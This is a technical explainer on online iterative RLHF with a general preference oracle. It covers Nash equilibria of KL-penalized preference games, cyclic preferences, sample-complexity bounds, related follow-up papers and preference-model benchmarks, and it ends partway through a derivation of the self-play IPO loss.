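# Online iterative RLHF with a general preference oracle

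## The preference oracle and the game between two language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to turn a language model that can continue any text into one whose answers people find useful. The model writes two responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and training makes responses like the winner more probable. Most versions of RLHF assume that a reward function gives each response a score and that the judge tends to pick the higher-scoring response.

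In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) dropped that assumption. They treated training as a game between two language models, each penalized for drifting from the initial model. "Online" and "iterative" mean that as the models change, the judge keeps comparing their new responses in large batches. The game comes from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* by Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024). Ye and colleagues added an account of how to learn its solution when nobody knows the judge's preferences beforehand.

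### Reward-based RLHF

Here, a language model is a *policy* π that assigns a probability π(a|x) to every possible response a to a prompt x. The *reference policy* π₀ is the model before preference training, usually one already trained on example dialogues.

Reward-based RLHF starts by collecting comparisons. It then fits a *reward model*, which reads one response and outputs a score r(x, a). To get from scores to choices it uses the Bradley–Terry model, under which the judge prefers a₁ to a₂ with probability

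σ(r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The fit chooses the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Finally, training looks for the policy that maximizes

average of r(x, a) over responses from π − (1/η)·KL(π‖π₀).

The second term is the *KL penalty*. KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away from π₀. Its weight is 1/η, so a large η means a weak penalty.

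The exact solution to this last problem multiplies each response's probability under π₀ by exp(η·r), then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

π_r(a|x) = π₀(a|x)·exp(η·r(x, a)) / Z

Solving this formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives (1/η)·(log Z − KL(π‖π_r)). Since log Z does not depend on π, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π_r, π_r is the unique maximizer.

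Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the separate reward model by solving the formula for the score of a response. The score equals (1/η)·log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) plus a constant that cancels when you compare two responses to the same prompt. DPO puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry probability and adjusts π directly to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

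### The preference oracle

Ye and colleagues replace the reward function with a *preference oracle*. Given a prompt x and two responses a₁ and a₂, the oracle prefers a₁ with probability P*(x, a₁, a₂). The learner never sees this probability. Each query returns one randomly drawn bit indicating which response won, so two queries on the same pair can give different results.

The only condition on the oracle is that P*(x, a₁, a₂) and P*(x, a₂, a₁) add up to one. An AI judge may violate even this by favoring whichever response it reads first. The oracle's preferences can be *cyclic*, meaning that it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A Bradley–Terry judge can't have cyclic preferences, because its scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

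One reason to allow cycles is that individual people may have cyclic preferences, though psychologists have argued over this since at least the 1960s. Another is that a group can have them even when every member is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) starts from Condorcet's classic example, in which one third of the people rank A over B over C, another third B over C over A, and the rest C over A over B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Comparisons pooled from many people to train a language model can therefore contain cycles even if no one person's preferences do.

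Liu and colleagues also prove that this is the only obstacle to matching majority preferences. Leaving ties aside, some set of scores puts every majority winner above the loser if and only if the responses contain no cycle. (Bradley–Terry asks for more than that, since it also has to get the percentages right.)

Cycles are uncommon with three responses. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of the ways of dividing a crowd among the six possible rankings produced a cycle. Cycles are much more likely with many responses. If at least three labelers each draw a ranking at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. I would not rely too heavily on this second result, because it assumes that no response is overwhelmingly better than the others, and a single cycle among nearly equal responses far down a list of hundreds is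 enough to count.

Ye and colleagues also point to a practical problem, which is that fitted Bradley–Terry models agree with the judge only around 70% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because if the judge splits 70–30 on every pair, no model can predict more than 70% of its choices.

### A cycle of three responses

For example, a single prompt might have three possible responses, A, B, and C, and a judge might prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 80%, and C to A 60%. Each entry in the table is the chance that the row's response beats the column's.

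| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The judge's percentages for "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" add up to 230. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of these statements, so a crowd of people with consistent rankings can't produce a total above 200. The judge could instead be an AI, for example, or a crowd in which some members have cyclic preferences themselves.

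Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to this judge, with each of the three pairs used equally often, gives scores of about 0.55 for A, 0 for B and −0.14 for C. Munos and colleagues showed that the best fit always reproduces each response's average win rate over the data, so we can check the scores against those averages. A's true average against the other two is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, and the scores give (σ(0.55) + σ(0.69))/2 = (0.634 + 0.666)/2 = 0.65. The averages also match for B, at 0.45, and for C, at 0.40.

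The fitted model gets the average win rates right but the individual pairs badly wrong. It predicts that A beats C 67% of the time, when A actually wins 40%. It also puts A's win rate over B at 63% instead of 90%, and B's over C at 53% instead of 80%. More data won't help, because these scores are already the best possible.

The error carries over into the trained model. With a uniform π₀ and η = 10, the formula π₀·exp(η·r) puts more than 99% of the probability on A. A policy that always answers C would beat this one about 60% of the time.

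The scores also depend on which pairs are used to fit the reward model. Munos and colleagues prove that this happens whenever Bradley–Terry fails to describe the judge exactly. In the example, suppose the training pairs come from a policy that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5. Every response wins half the time against that mixture, so the best fit gives all three the same score, and the reward model carries no information about the judge's strong preferences.

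### The game

If no score can rank the responses, "find the best response" stops making sense as a goal. A goal that survives is to find a policy that no other policy beats. Ye and colleagues write the contest between two policies as

J(π₁, π₂) = E[P*(x, a₁, a₂)] − (1/η)·KL(π₁‖π₀) + (1/η)·KL(π₂‖π₀).

The first term is the win rate: draw a prompt, let each policy produce a response, and ask how often the judge prefers the one from π₁. The second term lowers π₁'s score as it moves away from the reference policy. The third does the same to the rival, and has a plus sign because whatever the rival loses, π₁ gains. Training picks π₁ to make J large, against a π₂ that makes J small. (The payoff could have been the log-odds of P* instead of P* itself; Ye and colleagues say they chose the probability mostly for historical reasons.)

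They give several reasons for keeping the penalty. In practice, a *preference model*, a trained network that reads both responses and estimates P*, replaces the judge, and it tends to be accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on. Human labelers also make mistakes. Finally, the penalty keeps the policy random, as a language model should be. They interpret η as how much you trust the oracle.

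A pair of policies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can improve its score by changing only its own policy. Each policy is then a *best response* to the other, meaning it scores highest against it. Munos and colleagues proved that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. Existence follows from a standard minimax theorem, because the win rate is linear in each policy and the KL terms make the objective concave in the maximizing player's policy and convex in the minimizing player's. They prove uniqueness using a condition on gradients, but there is a shorter proof.

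To show that the equilibrium is unique, suppose (p, q) and (p′, q′) are both equilibria. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value v. Since p′ gets at least v against any opponent and no policy gets more than v against q, J(p′, q) = v. So p and p′ are both best responses to q. Because the KL penalty is strictly convex, each policy has only one best response, so p = p′. The same argument gives q = q′.

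The penalty is doing real work here. Without it, if the judge is indifferent between two responses, every mixture of them is an equilibrium.

Both players end up with the same policy because the game is symmetric. Swapping the players turns J into 1 − J, so if (p, q) is an equilibrium, then (q, p) is one too. Since there is only one equilibrium, p = q. Ye and colleagues give this argument, but two of their inequalities have minus signs on the second player's KL terms where they need plus signs. The argument still holds after the correction. The shared policy is the *Nash policy*, π*, and J(π*, π*) = 1/2 because both players use the same policy. Ye and colleagues also show that the equilibrium holds prompt by prompt, so an example with one prompt loses no generality.

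### The fixed-point condition

Hold the rival at π* and ask what the first player should do. The rival's penalty is now a constant, so what remains is to maximize the average of P*(a ≻ π*) minus (1/η)·KL(π‖π₀), where P*(a ≻ π*) is the chance that response a beats a response drawn from π*. This is the reward problem from before, with the win rate against π* in place of r. The old solution applies, and since the best response to π* is π* itself,

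π*(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x)·exp(η·P*(a ≻ π*)).

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give this derivation in the same notation in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) write the same condition in terms of log probabilities in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) contains a proof of the condition for finite sets of responses, which also covers judges who are certain about some pairs.

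Unlike the reward formula, this one has π* on both sides, because the "reward" of a response is its win rate against π* itself. So you can use the condition to test a candidate policy, but you can't compute π* directly from it.

We can bound how much π* differs from π₀ without solving the game. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, π*(a|x)/π₀(a|x) always lies between e^(−η) and e^η. At η = 1, no response can be more than about 2.7 times as probable under π* as under π₀. At η = 10 the limit is about 22,000, so a response with a probability of one in a trillion under π₀ has a probability of at most about one in 45 million under π*.

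### Solving the example

Without a penalty, the Nash policy for the three responses is (0.375, 0.125, 0.5), the same mixture that led the reward model to score them all equally. Under this policy, each response has a win rate of one half against the mixture. In a three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to how far the win probability between the other two is from one half. That distance is 0.3 for B against C, 0.1 for C against A, and 0.4 for A against B, so A, B and C get shares in the ratio 3 : 1 : 4. A's win rate, for example, is 0.5·0.375 + 0.9·0.125 + 0.4·0.5 = 0.5.

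Liu and colleagues prove that, without a penalty and without ties, the equilibrium puts all the probability on one response exactly when that response beats each of the others by majority. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53%, so the equilibrium gives it all the probability.

With the penalty added and a uniform π₀, the Nash policy at η = 1 is about (0.368, 0.317, 0.315). We can check this using each response's win rate against this mixture, which is 0.595 for A, 0.447 for B and 0.442 for C. Exponentiating these win rates gives 1.81, 1.56 and 1.56, and dividing each by their sum gives the same three probabilities, up to rounding.

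At η = 10, the claimed answer is (0.478, 0.159, 0.363), and the win rates against it are 0.5275, 0.4177 and 0.5000. Multiplying these rates by 10 and exponentiating gives roughly 195, 65 and 148, which sum to 408. Dividing each by 408 gives 0.478, 0.159 and 0.363, which matches the claimed answer.

The simplest way to try to find these numbers is to start from π₀, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. At η = 1 this settles to three decimals after three rounds, but at η = 10 it never settles. The most likely response after rounds three, four and five is C, then B, then A, because each policy responds to the previous one and moves further around the cycle. Moving only halfway to the new policy each time makes the process settle in this example. For a real language model, whose possible responses can't all be listed, finding the fixed point is a serious computational problem,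 and Ye and colleagues' theory assumes a routine that solves it.

| η | Nash policy (A, B, C) | Strongest single response against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368, 0.317, 0.315 | A, wins 59.5% |
| 10 | 0.478, 0.159, 0.363 | A, wins 52.7% |
| 100 | 0.392, 0.122, 0.485 | C, wins 50.3% |
| no penalty | 0.375, 0.125, 0.500 | all three, 50% |

At η = 1 the policy is still close to the uniform starting point π₀, and a rival that always answers A beats it almost as often as it beats π₀, which is 60% of the time. As the penalty weakens, A's share rises to 0.478 and then falls to 0.375 in the unpenalized game. A rises at first because it does very well against B, which the policy still answers fairly often under a moderate penalty. As the penalty weakens further, B becomes rare, A wins less often, and C, which beats A, becomes the most likely response. A is still the most likely response at η = 10,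 so C overtakes it only under a weaker penalty than that.

### What an approximate Nash policy guarantees

A learner with finite data won't hit π* exactly. Ye and colleagues call a policy π̂ an *ε-approximate Nash policy* if

J(π*, π*) − min over π′ of J(π̂, π′) ≤ ε.

Since the first term is 1/2, π̂ scores at least 1/2 − ε against every rival. A related measure, the *duality gap*, takes a policy for each player and adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. If both players use π̂, the two gains are equal, so the duality gap is at most 2ε.

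Scores are not win rates, though. Spelling out J, much as *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does, turns the guarantee into

win rate of π̂ against π′ ≥ 1/2 − ε + (1/η)·(KL(π̂‖π₀) − KL(π′‖π₀)).

When the penalty is weak enough to ignore, the last term drops out, and no policy beats π̂ with probability greater than 0.5 + ε. With a stronger penalty, a policy further from π₀ than π̂ is may win more often than that. In the example at η = 10, "always answer A" beats the exact Nash policy 52.7% of the time. This doesn't break the equilibrium because the policy's KL divergence from the uniform policy is log 3, or about 1.10, so the penalty subtracts 0.11 from its score, which is only 0.426.

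A strong penalty also makes a small ε easy to get, so a value of ε means little unless you know η. At η = 10, the best penalized score any rival can reach against the untrained model π₀ is (1/η)·log Z = 0.527, where Z is computed with win rates against π₀ as the rewards. π₀ is therefore already a 0.027-approximate Nash policy, even though "always answer A" beats it 60% of the time. With no penalty, its ε would be 0.1.

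The guarantee can be read as a plain win rate against a rival only if η is large relative to the rival's KL divergence from π₀. A rival that always gives the same response a has a divergence of log(1/π₀(a|x)). For three equally likely responses, this is 1.10, and η = 100 makes its effect negligible. For a text of several hundred words, the divergence can run into the hundreds because π₀(a|x) is a product of one probability per word, so η would have to be far larger.

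## How many comparisons the learner needs and how to collect them

The Nash policy depends on the oracle's preferences P*, which the learner can only estimate from comparisons. Ye and colleagues work out how many comparisons are enough, first for a dataset collected in advance and then for one that grows during training. In both cases they assume that P* is on the learner's finite list of N candidate preference functions and that the learner can solve the resulting games exactly.

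### Learning from a fixed dataset

Each of the n records in the dataset holds a prompt, two responses and the oracle's choice. The learner can find the candidate P̂ that makes these choices most likely and then compute its Nash policy, but P̂ may be badly wrong about pairs that rarely occur in the data. If P̂ overrates an unusual response, training will push the policy toward that response.

Ye and colleagues' Algorithm 1 guards against this with pessimism:

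1. Fit P̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every candidate that nearly agrees with P̂ on the dataset. The squared differences between their predictions, added up over all n pairs, must come to at most log(N/δ), where δ is the acceptable probability of failure.
3. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case score, where the worst case ranges over all rivals and all the candidates kept in step 2.

With high probability, P* is among the candidates kept, so every policy's true score is at least its worst-case score. The chosen policy has the highest worst-case score, so its true score is below the Nash policy's by at most the gap between the Nash policy's true and worst-case scores. The data therefore only need to be sufficient to estimate how the Nash policy does against its rivals.

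Theorem 1 turns this into a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy is an ε-approximate Nash policy with

ε = 4β·√(C/n), where β² = 2·log(N/δ).

C is the *coverage coefficient*. It is the largest value, over all rivals and all candidates P, of

(average of P − P̂ when π* meets the rival)² / (average of (P − P̂)² over the data).

C is large if some candidate agrees with the fit on the data but disagrees about a contest involving the Nash policy.

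For a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and a target error of ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 54,000·C comparisons. Halving ε quadruples this. Going from a million candidates to a trillion less than doubles it, because the requirement depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidates, N. But a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, and counting each one as a candidate raises the requirement to about 35 trillion·C. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding how the requirement scales than for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

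In the three-response example at η = 10, with candidates that include every possible set of preferences, the coefficient C is about 1.6 if the dataset draws both responses uniformly. If it draws B only 1% of the time and the other two equally often, C rises to about 36, because the data contain little information about how the Nash policy does against a rival that always answers B. This increases the number of comparisons needed from about 87,000 to about two million.

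Ye and colleagues expect C to become extremely large for real language models, and give two pieces of evidence. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that the average ratio π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) rose above exp(25), or about 70 billion, during RLHF. Ye and colleagues also considered using Gemma 7B to generate training data for Gemma 2B, and measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the two models.

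These numbers are probability ratios, which limit how large C can get but don't measure it directly. C can be small even when the ratios are huge, if preferences depend on a few features of a response and the data cover those features. The KL penalty also limits the ratios to at most e^η, both for the Nash policy and for the one rival policy used in the proof of Theorem 1. If π₀ wrote both responses in every pair, the relevant coverage is therefore at most e^(2η), which is 7.4 at η = 1 and 485 million at η = 10. At η = 1, the total is about 400,000 comparisons. So the case against fixed datasets is strong when the penalty is weak (large η) or when a different model wrote the data, and much weaker otherwise.

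### Collecting comparisons during training

Algorithm 2 lets the learner choose what to compare. It runs for T rounds, and each round collects a large batch of m comparisons, since updating a language model after every single comparison would be too expensive. In round t:

1. The learner fits P̂_t to all the comparisons so far.
2. The *main agent* becomes the Nash policy of P̂_t.
3. The *enhancer* becomes the policy whose contest with the main agent is the most uncertain.
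4. For each of m new prompts, each policy writes one response, and the oracle picks the better one.

The main agent takes the current fit at face value, with no pessimism or optimism, and all the exploration is left to the enhancer. To measure uncertainty, Ye and colleagues use the *information ratio* Γ_t(π₁, π₂), which is the largest value over all candidates P of

|average of P − P̂_t when π₁ meets π₂| / √(λ + sum over earlier rounds of the average of (P − P̂_t)²).

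The numerator is how much a candidate and the fit disagree about a new contest, and the denominator is how much they disagree about the contests so far, plus a small constant λ to keep it above zero. A high ratio means that a candidate could match the fit on nearly everything the learner has seen and still differ from it on the new contest.

The *eluder coefficient* d limits how often this can happen. It is the largest total that min(1, Γ_t²) can reach over T rounds, whatever policies the learner plays. If the win probabilities of different response pairs are unrelated, the squared ratio for a pair falls roughly as one over the number of rounds spent on it, so each pair adds only about log T to the total. With many possible responses, the sum over all pairs is still too large, and d is small only if comparing some responses teaches the learner about others. For example, Ye and colleagues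 show that for a Bradley–Terry judge whose scores are linear in a list of features, the ratio depends on how much the two policies differ in feature directions that earlier rounds have barely explored.

Theorem 2 takes T to be the smallest number of rounds that is at least 2d, and sets

m = 18·T·log(2TN/δ)/ε².

With probability at least 1 − δ, the main agent in at least one round is then an ε-approximate Nash policy.

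The proof bounds the main agent's error in each round by its uncertainty against its strongest rival. The enhancer maximizes uncertainty, so its uncertainty ratio is at least as large as that rival's. The error is therefore at most 3√2·β·Γ_t, where β now stands for √(2T·log(2TN/δ)/m). The choice of m makes β equal to ε/3. Over T rounds, the values of min(1, Γ_t²) add up to at most d, so in some round the value is at most d/T ≤ 1/2. In that round, the error is at most 3√2·(ε/3)·(1/√2) = ε.

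With d = 5, T = 10, and N, δ and ε as before, m is about 357,000, and the total is about 3.6 million comparisons. This is fewer than Theorem 1 requires when C exceeds about 66.

Since both m and the number of rounds are proportional to T, the total grows roughly as d²/ε². One factor of d seems to come from the proof, which accounts for sampling error separately in each round. Bounding the error over all rounds together should remove it.

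The theorem doesn't identify which round is the good one. Ye and colleagues propose choosing it with a validation set, but ε depends on a policy's strongest possible rival, which ordinary comparisons won't reveal. In principle, the learner could choose the round in which the enhancer's uncertainty was lowest, since the proof bounds each round's error by a multiple of that uncertainty.

Computation is a bigger gap between theory and practice. The theorem assumes the exact Nash solver and an exact search for the most uncertain opponent, and nobody has either for a language model. It also doesn't guarantee that the enhancer is a good policy, and the enhancer could be a terrible one that happens to be informative. Ye and colleagues therefore describe a second version, which limits the enhancer's KL divergence from the main agent. The limit shrinks as uncertainty falls, so the enhancer also approaches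 the Nash policy, though more slowly. This version is their rationale for using rejection sampling as the enhancer in practice.

### Is the enhancer necessary?

Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that a learner can do without one. In their *greedy sampling*, the first response comes from the Nash policy of the current fit and the second from π₀. They measure performance by *regret*, the sum of the policy's errors over T comparisons, and prove that it grows logarithmically in T. The average error therefore falls roughly as 1/T, so reaching an average error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε².

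The faster rate comes from the KL penalty. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses an argument that can be simplified as follows. Let X be the error of the learned policy π̂. Let D be the distance between π̂ and its strongest rival, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. Let e be the largest error in the fit's estimate of how often a response beats π̂.

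- If the rival were π̂ itself, the fit would be exactly right, because any policy beats itself half the time. The fit's error about the rival is therefore at most D·e, and X is no larger than this.
- The rival is the best response to π̂, and the KL penalty makes it costly to be far from a best response. This gives D² ≤ 2ηX.

Together these give X ≤ e·√(2ηX), and so X ≤ 2η·e². e² typically falls as 1/n, so X does too. Without the penalty, only the first step applies, and X falls as 1/√n.

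The error e must be small for every response that matters, but the data only guarantee that it is small on average over the pairs the learner compared. To get from the average to individual responses, Wu and colleagues use the limit on probability ratios, which ensures that π₀'s responses cover, at least to some extent, every policy that could be optimal. Each time the proof switches from one policy to another, the bound gains another factor of e^η.

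Their theorem states an overall factor of exp(η), but the proof in their appendix gives one that grows like η³·exp(9η), and Lee and colleagues also quote the result with exp(9η). The table compares the rates at ε = 0.1, ignoring all other constants.

| η | 1/ε² (Ye and colleagues) | exp(η)/ε (Wu and colleagues, as stated) | exp(9η)/ε (from their proof) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 27 | 81,000 |
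| 10 | 100 | 220,000 | about 10^40 |

Even with the smaller factor, greedy sampling has the better guarantee at η = 10 only if ε is below about 0.00005.

A strong penalty calls for a small ε, which favors the faster rate. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, the untrained model π₀ is always an η/8-approximate Nash policy. At η = 1, π₀ is a 0.125-approximate Nash policy for any judge, so a target of ε = 0.1 requires very little improvement.

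Wu and colleagues also analyze a fixed dataset, where the learner plays the Nash policy of the fit. For this setting they state all the constants. At η = 1, with pairs from π₀ and the same N, δ and ε, their theorem requires about 16 million comparisons, while the pessimistic method requires 400,000. Their theorem requires fewer than the pessimistic method only when ε is below about 0.0025. For comparison, π₀ has an error of 0.0026 before any training in the three-response example at η = 1.

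These are upper bounds, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factors are necessary. In their simulations with six possible responses and η = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than a method with extra exploration. The exact enhancer was too hard to compute, so they replaced it with the winner of a small tournament. Greedy sampling also converged at η = 2 and η = 3. If regret grew like exp(9η), raising η from 1 to 3 would multiply it by about 66 million, so the proved factor is probably far too pessimistic for problems this small. The simulations provide no evidence about weak penalties or language models.

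### Replacing the exponential factor with assumptions about features

Lee and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by assuming more about the judge. In their *bilinear* model, a known function φ turns each prompt and response into a list of k numbers, and

P*(x, a₁, a₂) = μ(φ(x, a₁)ᵀ·Θ·φ(x, a₂)).

Here μ is an increasing function such as the sigmoid, and Θ is an unknown k × k matrix that is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the two responses flips the sign of the result. Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, this model allows cycles. With k = 2, you can place three responses at equal angles around a circle and choose Θ so that each one beats the next. Two features are also enough to represent the 90–80–60 judge from the earlier example, because a 3 × 3 skew-symmetric matrix has rank at most two.

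Their main agent is greedy too, but the second response comes from an exploration policy that must cover the whole feature space. In every direction, the average squared feature value has to be at least some constant C_min > 0. Regret then grows at most as

η·k⁴·(log T)²/C_min,

leaving out constants that depend on μ. Going from η = 1 to η = 10 multiplies this by only 10. As the penalty vanishes, a second bound takes over, in which regret grows roughly as √T, so the guarantee never becomes empty as Wu and colleagues' does. The result also holds for other penalties of the same general shape as KL, since the argument above uses only the fact that the penalty is strongly convex.

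The bound now grows quickly with the number of features, k. Feature vectors have length at most one, so C_min can't exceed 1/k, and the bound grows at least as k⁵. This factor is 100,000 for ten features and about 10^18 for 4,096, a typical width for a language model's internal representation. Lee and colleagues also analyze a method for problems with many features, which explores first and then commits to one policy. It uses a low-rank Θ to avoid the k⁴ factor, but its regret grows as √T and still depends on C_min.

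### Fixed datasets without pessimism

Two papers from 2026 drop pessimism in the fixed-dataset setting as well. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) fits a preference model by least squares and plays that model's Nash policy. It proves that the error falls as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for Algorithm 1.

They still need P* to be among the candidates, and they still need coverage. The data must be informative about the Nash policy against every possible rival. Their coverage measure is somewhat stricter than C because it takes the worst pair of candidates separately for each prompt and pair of responses. They cite a 2022 result by Cui and Du that this kind of coverage is necessary for solving two-player zero-sum games from fixed data. So if C is extremely large for language models, a better rate in n won't make the fixed dataset adequate.

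The learner also cannot check this coverage condition in advance, because it depends on the Nash policy the learner is trying to find. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, replace it with a condition on π₀, which the learner knows. They require the data to cover every contest in which one player plays any policy and the others play π₀. Their method's error also falls as 1/n, for any number of players, but with two players it carries a factor of exp(2η), which comes from the same limit on probability ratios.

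Their coverage constant is even more of a problem for language models. It is a ratio of probabilities that ignores what can be learned about one response from another, and it must cover every possible player, including one who always gives the rarest response in the dataset. The constant is therefore at least as large as the number of possible responses, which is astronomical for text.

Zhang and colleagues replace the exact solver with self-play, in which each policy repeatedly takes a small penalized step against the other. They prove that the final policies keep the 1/n guarantee, plus an optimization error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps. Chen and Zhang also have an iterative method, but its error falls only as 1/√n, and it finds a weaker kind of equilibrium that allows the players to coordinate.

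## Running the training loop and judging its results

In their experiment, Ye and colleagues replaced Theorem 2's exact Nash solver and exact search for the enhancer with approximations. They ran three rounds of this loop:

1. Train a preference model on all the comparisons so far.
2. Starting again from π₀, train the main agent to approximate that preference model's Nash policy, using a loss called self-play IPO.
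3. For each prompt, draw four responses from the main agent and hold a small tournament between them. The winner is the enhancer's response.
4. Ask the oracle to compare the enhancer's response with one from the main agent, and add the result to the data.

Three rounds are few by the theorem's standards. They would be enough only if the eluder coefficient were at most 1.5.

### The preference model

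The preference model is a language model fine-tuned to read a prompt and two responses, labeled A and B, and output the letter of the better one. Its probability of outputting "A" is the estimate P̂(x, a₁, a₂).

Pairwise preference models often favor the response in one position, so Ye and colleagues randomly swap the two responses in the training data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out that the order still affects the prediction after shuffling. This bias matters little in self-play training, because both responses come from the same policy and each order is equally likely. It can still skew a comparison between two different models unless the evaluator judges each pair in both orders or randomizes the order.

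Ye and colleagues tested their preference models on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a model picks the better of two responses. The preference model based on LLaMA3-8B scored 94.8% on reasoning, against 87.8% for a Bradley–Terry model with the same starting point and data. With the smaller Gemma-2B, the scores were 80.7% and 74.2%. Scores in the other three categories differed by less than two points in both comparisons. Ye and colleagues had tuned the data mixture and settings mainly for the Bradley–Terry model, so if anything the comparison favored it.

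They suggest that the preference model generalizes better, since the training data contained little math and code. That description of the data seems inconsistent with their list of datasets, in which about 150,000 of the 700,000 training pairs for the LLaMA3-8B model came from UltraInteract, a collection of math, coding and logic problems.

The reasoning gap also isn't evidence of cyclic preferences. A model that reads two solutions side by side can look for the step where they diverge, while a reward model scores each solution alone. Seeing both solutions would help even if the judge's preferences fitted a ranking perfectly.

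Later work lets us separate these two explanations. Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model takes one response at a time, like a reward model, but outputs a short list of numbers instead of a single score. It compares two lists with a bilinear formula like the one Lee and colleagues assume, so its preferences can form cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an ordinary score to this model, because a small General Preference Model can't always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. The table compares these models with Bradley–Terry models on the same data. Its last two rows use *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench in which a model must pick the best of four responses.

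| Comparison (7–8B models) | Average: Bradley–Terry | Average: alternative | Reasoning or math: Bradley–Terry | Reasoning or math: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, A/B model | 85.0 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 94.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, General Preference Model | 90.6 | 91.9 | 96.5 | 95.4 |
| Huang and colleagues, General Preference Model | 70.1 | 70.1 | 64.5 | 62.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, hybrid | 70.1 | 71.0 | 64.5 | 60.1 |

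Allowing cyclic preferences while still reading each response separately gave no gain in reasoning or math at this size. The Bradley–Terry model in the second row, which had newer training data and a newer base model, scored higher on reasoning than the 2024 preference model. The differences in the averages are also small. When Huang and colleagues dropped a normalization step from a larger version of their hybrid, its average rose from 70.7 to 71.3, so a gap of less than a point doesn't mean much.

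Reading the responses together may still help. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025), a pairwise model beat a scalar one on in-house test sets, including some unlike its training data, but only matched it on RewardBench. The 2024 comparison can't be repeated directly on the newer RewardBench 2, which *CE-RM* (2026) notes is incompatible with pairwise models by design. One benchmark is also a weak basis for choosing a model. For example, *PaTaRM* (2025) describes a scalar model that did very well on RewardBench but much worse on RM-Bench.

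The General Preference Model has a clear advantage when the data contain cycles. Zhang and colleagues built datasets with cyclic preferences by ranking some pairs of responses by honesty, others by truthfulness and others by helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, and the Bradley–Terry model 50 to 63%. A ranking can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so its maximum accuracy is 67% if the test contains all three equally often. The Bradley–Terry model came close to that maximum in three of the four datasets, although Zhang and colleagues compare its results to random guessing.

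### How often AI judges have cyclic preferences

These results don't show how often cycles occur when no one builds them in. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had an AI judge compare three models' responses to the same instruction, two at a time and in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive for 4 to 8% of instructions, depending on the three models, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive for 21 to 23%.

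A judge that chose at random for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles look mostly like noise. Swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of its three preferences for over 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo gives better evidence of real cycles, since some remained even where the order made no difference. Adding a checklist of criteria to the prompt slightly reduced the number of cycles, and asking the judge to reason step by step increased it.

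When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. That doesn't rule out cycles on individual prompts, which matter for training because the Nash policy is defined prompt by prompt. Cycles were most common among three models of about equal quality, and the responses compared during training come from the same model or close relatives. But if the responses are nearly equal in quality, getting their order wrong usually does little harm.

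Both judges in this study are old, and newer ones may have different rates. Ye and colleagues don't report how often their own oracle had cyclic preferences.

### Self-play IPO

Azar and colleagues introduced identity preference optimization (IPO) in 2023 as a way to train on preferences without a reward model. Write g(a) for log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)), the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of response a. For each pair with winner a⁺ and loser a⁻, the IPO loss is

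(g(a⁺) − g(a⁻) − η/2)².

At first sight this pushes every winner ahead of every loser by η/2. But the judge's choices are random, and the same pair can appear with either response as the winner. If a beats a′ with probability p, then the average loss for this pair is, up to a constant,

(g(a) − g(a′) − η·(p − 1/2))².

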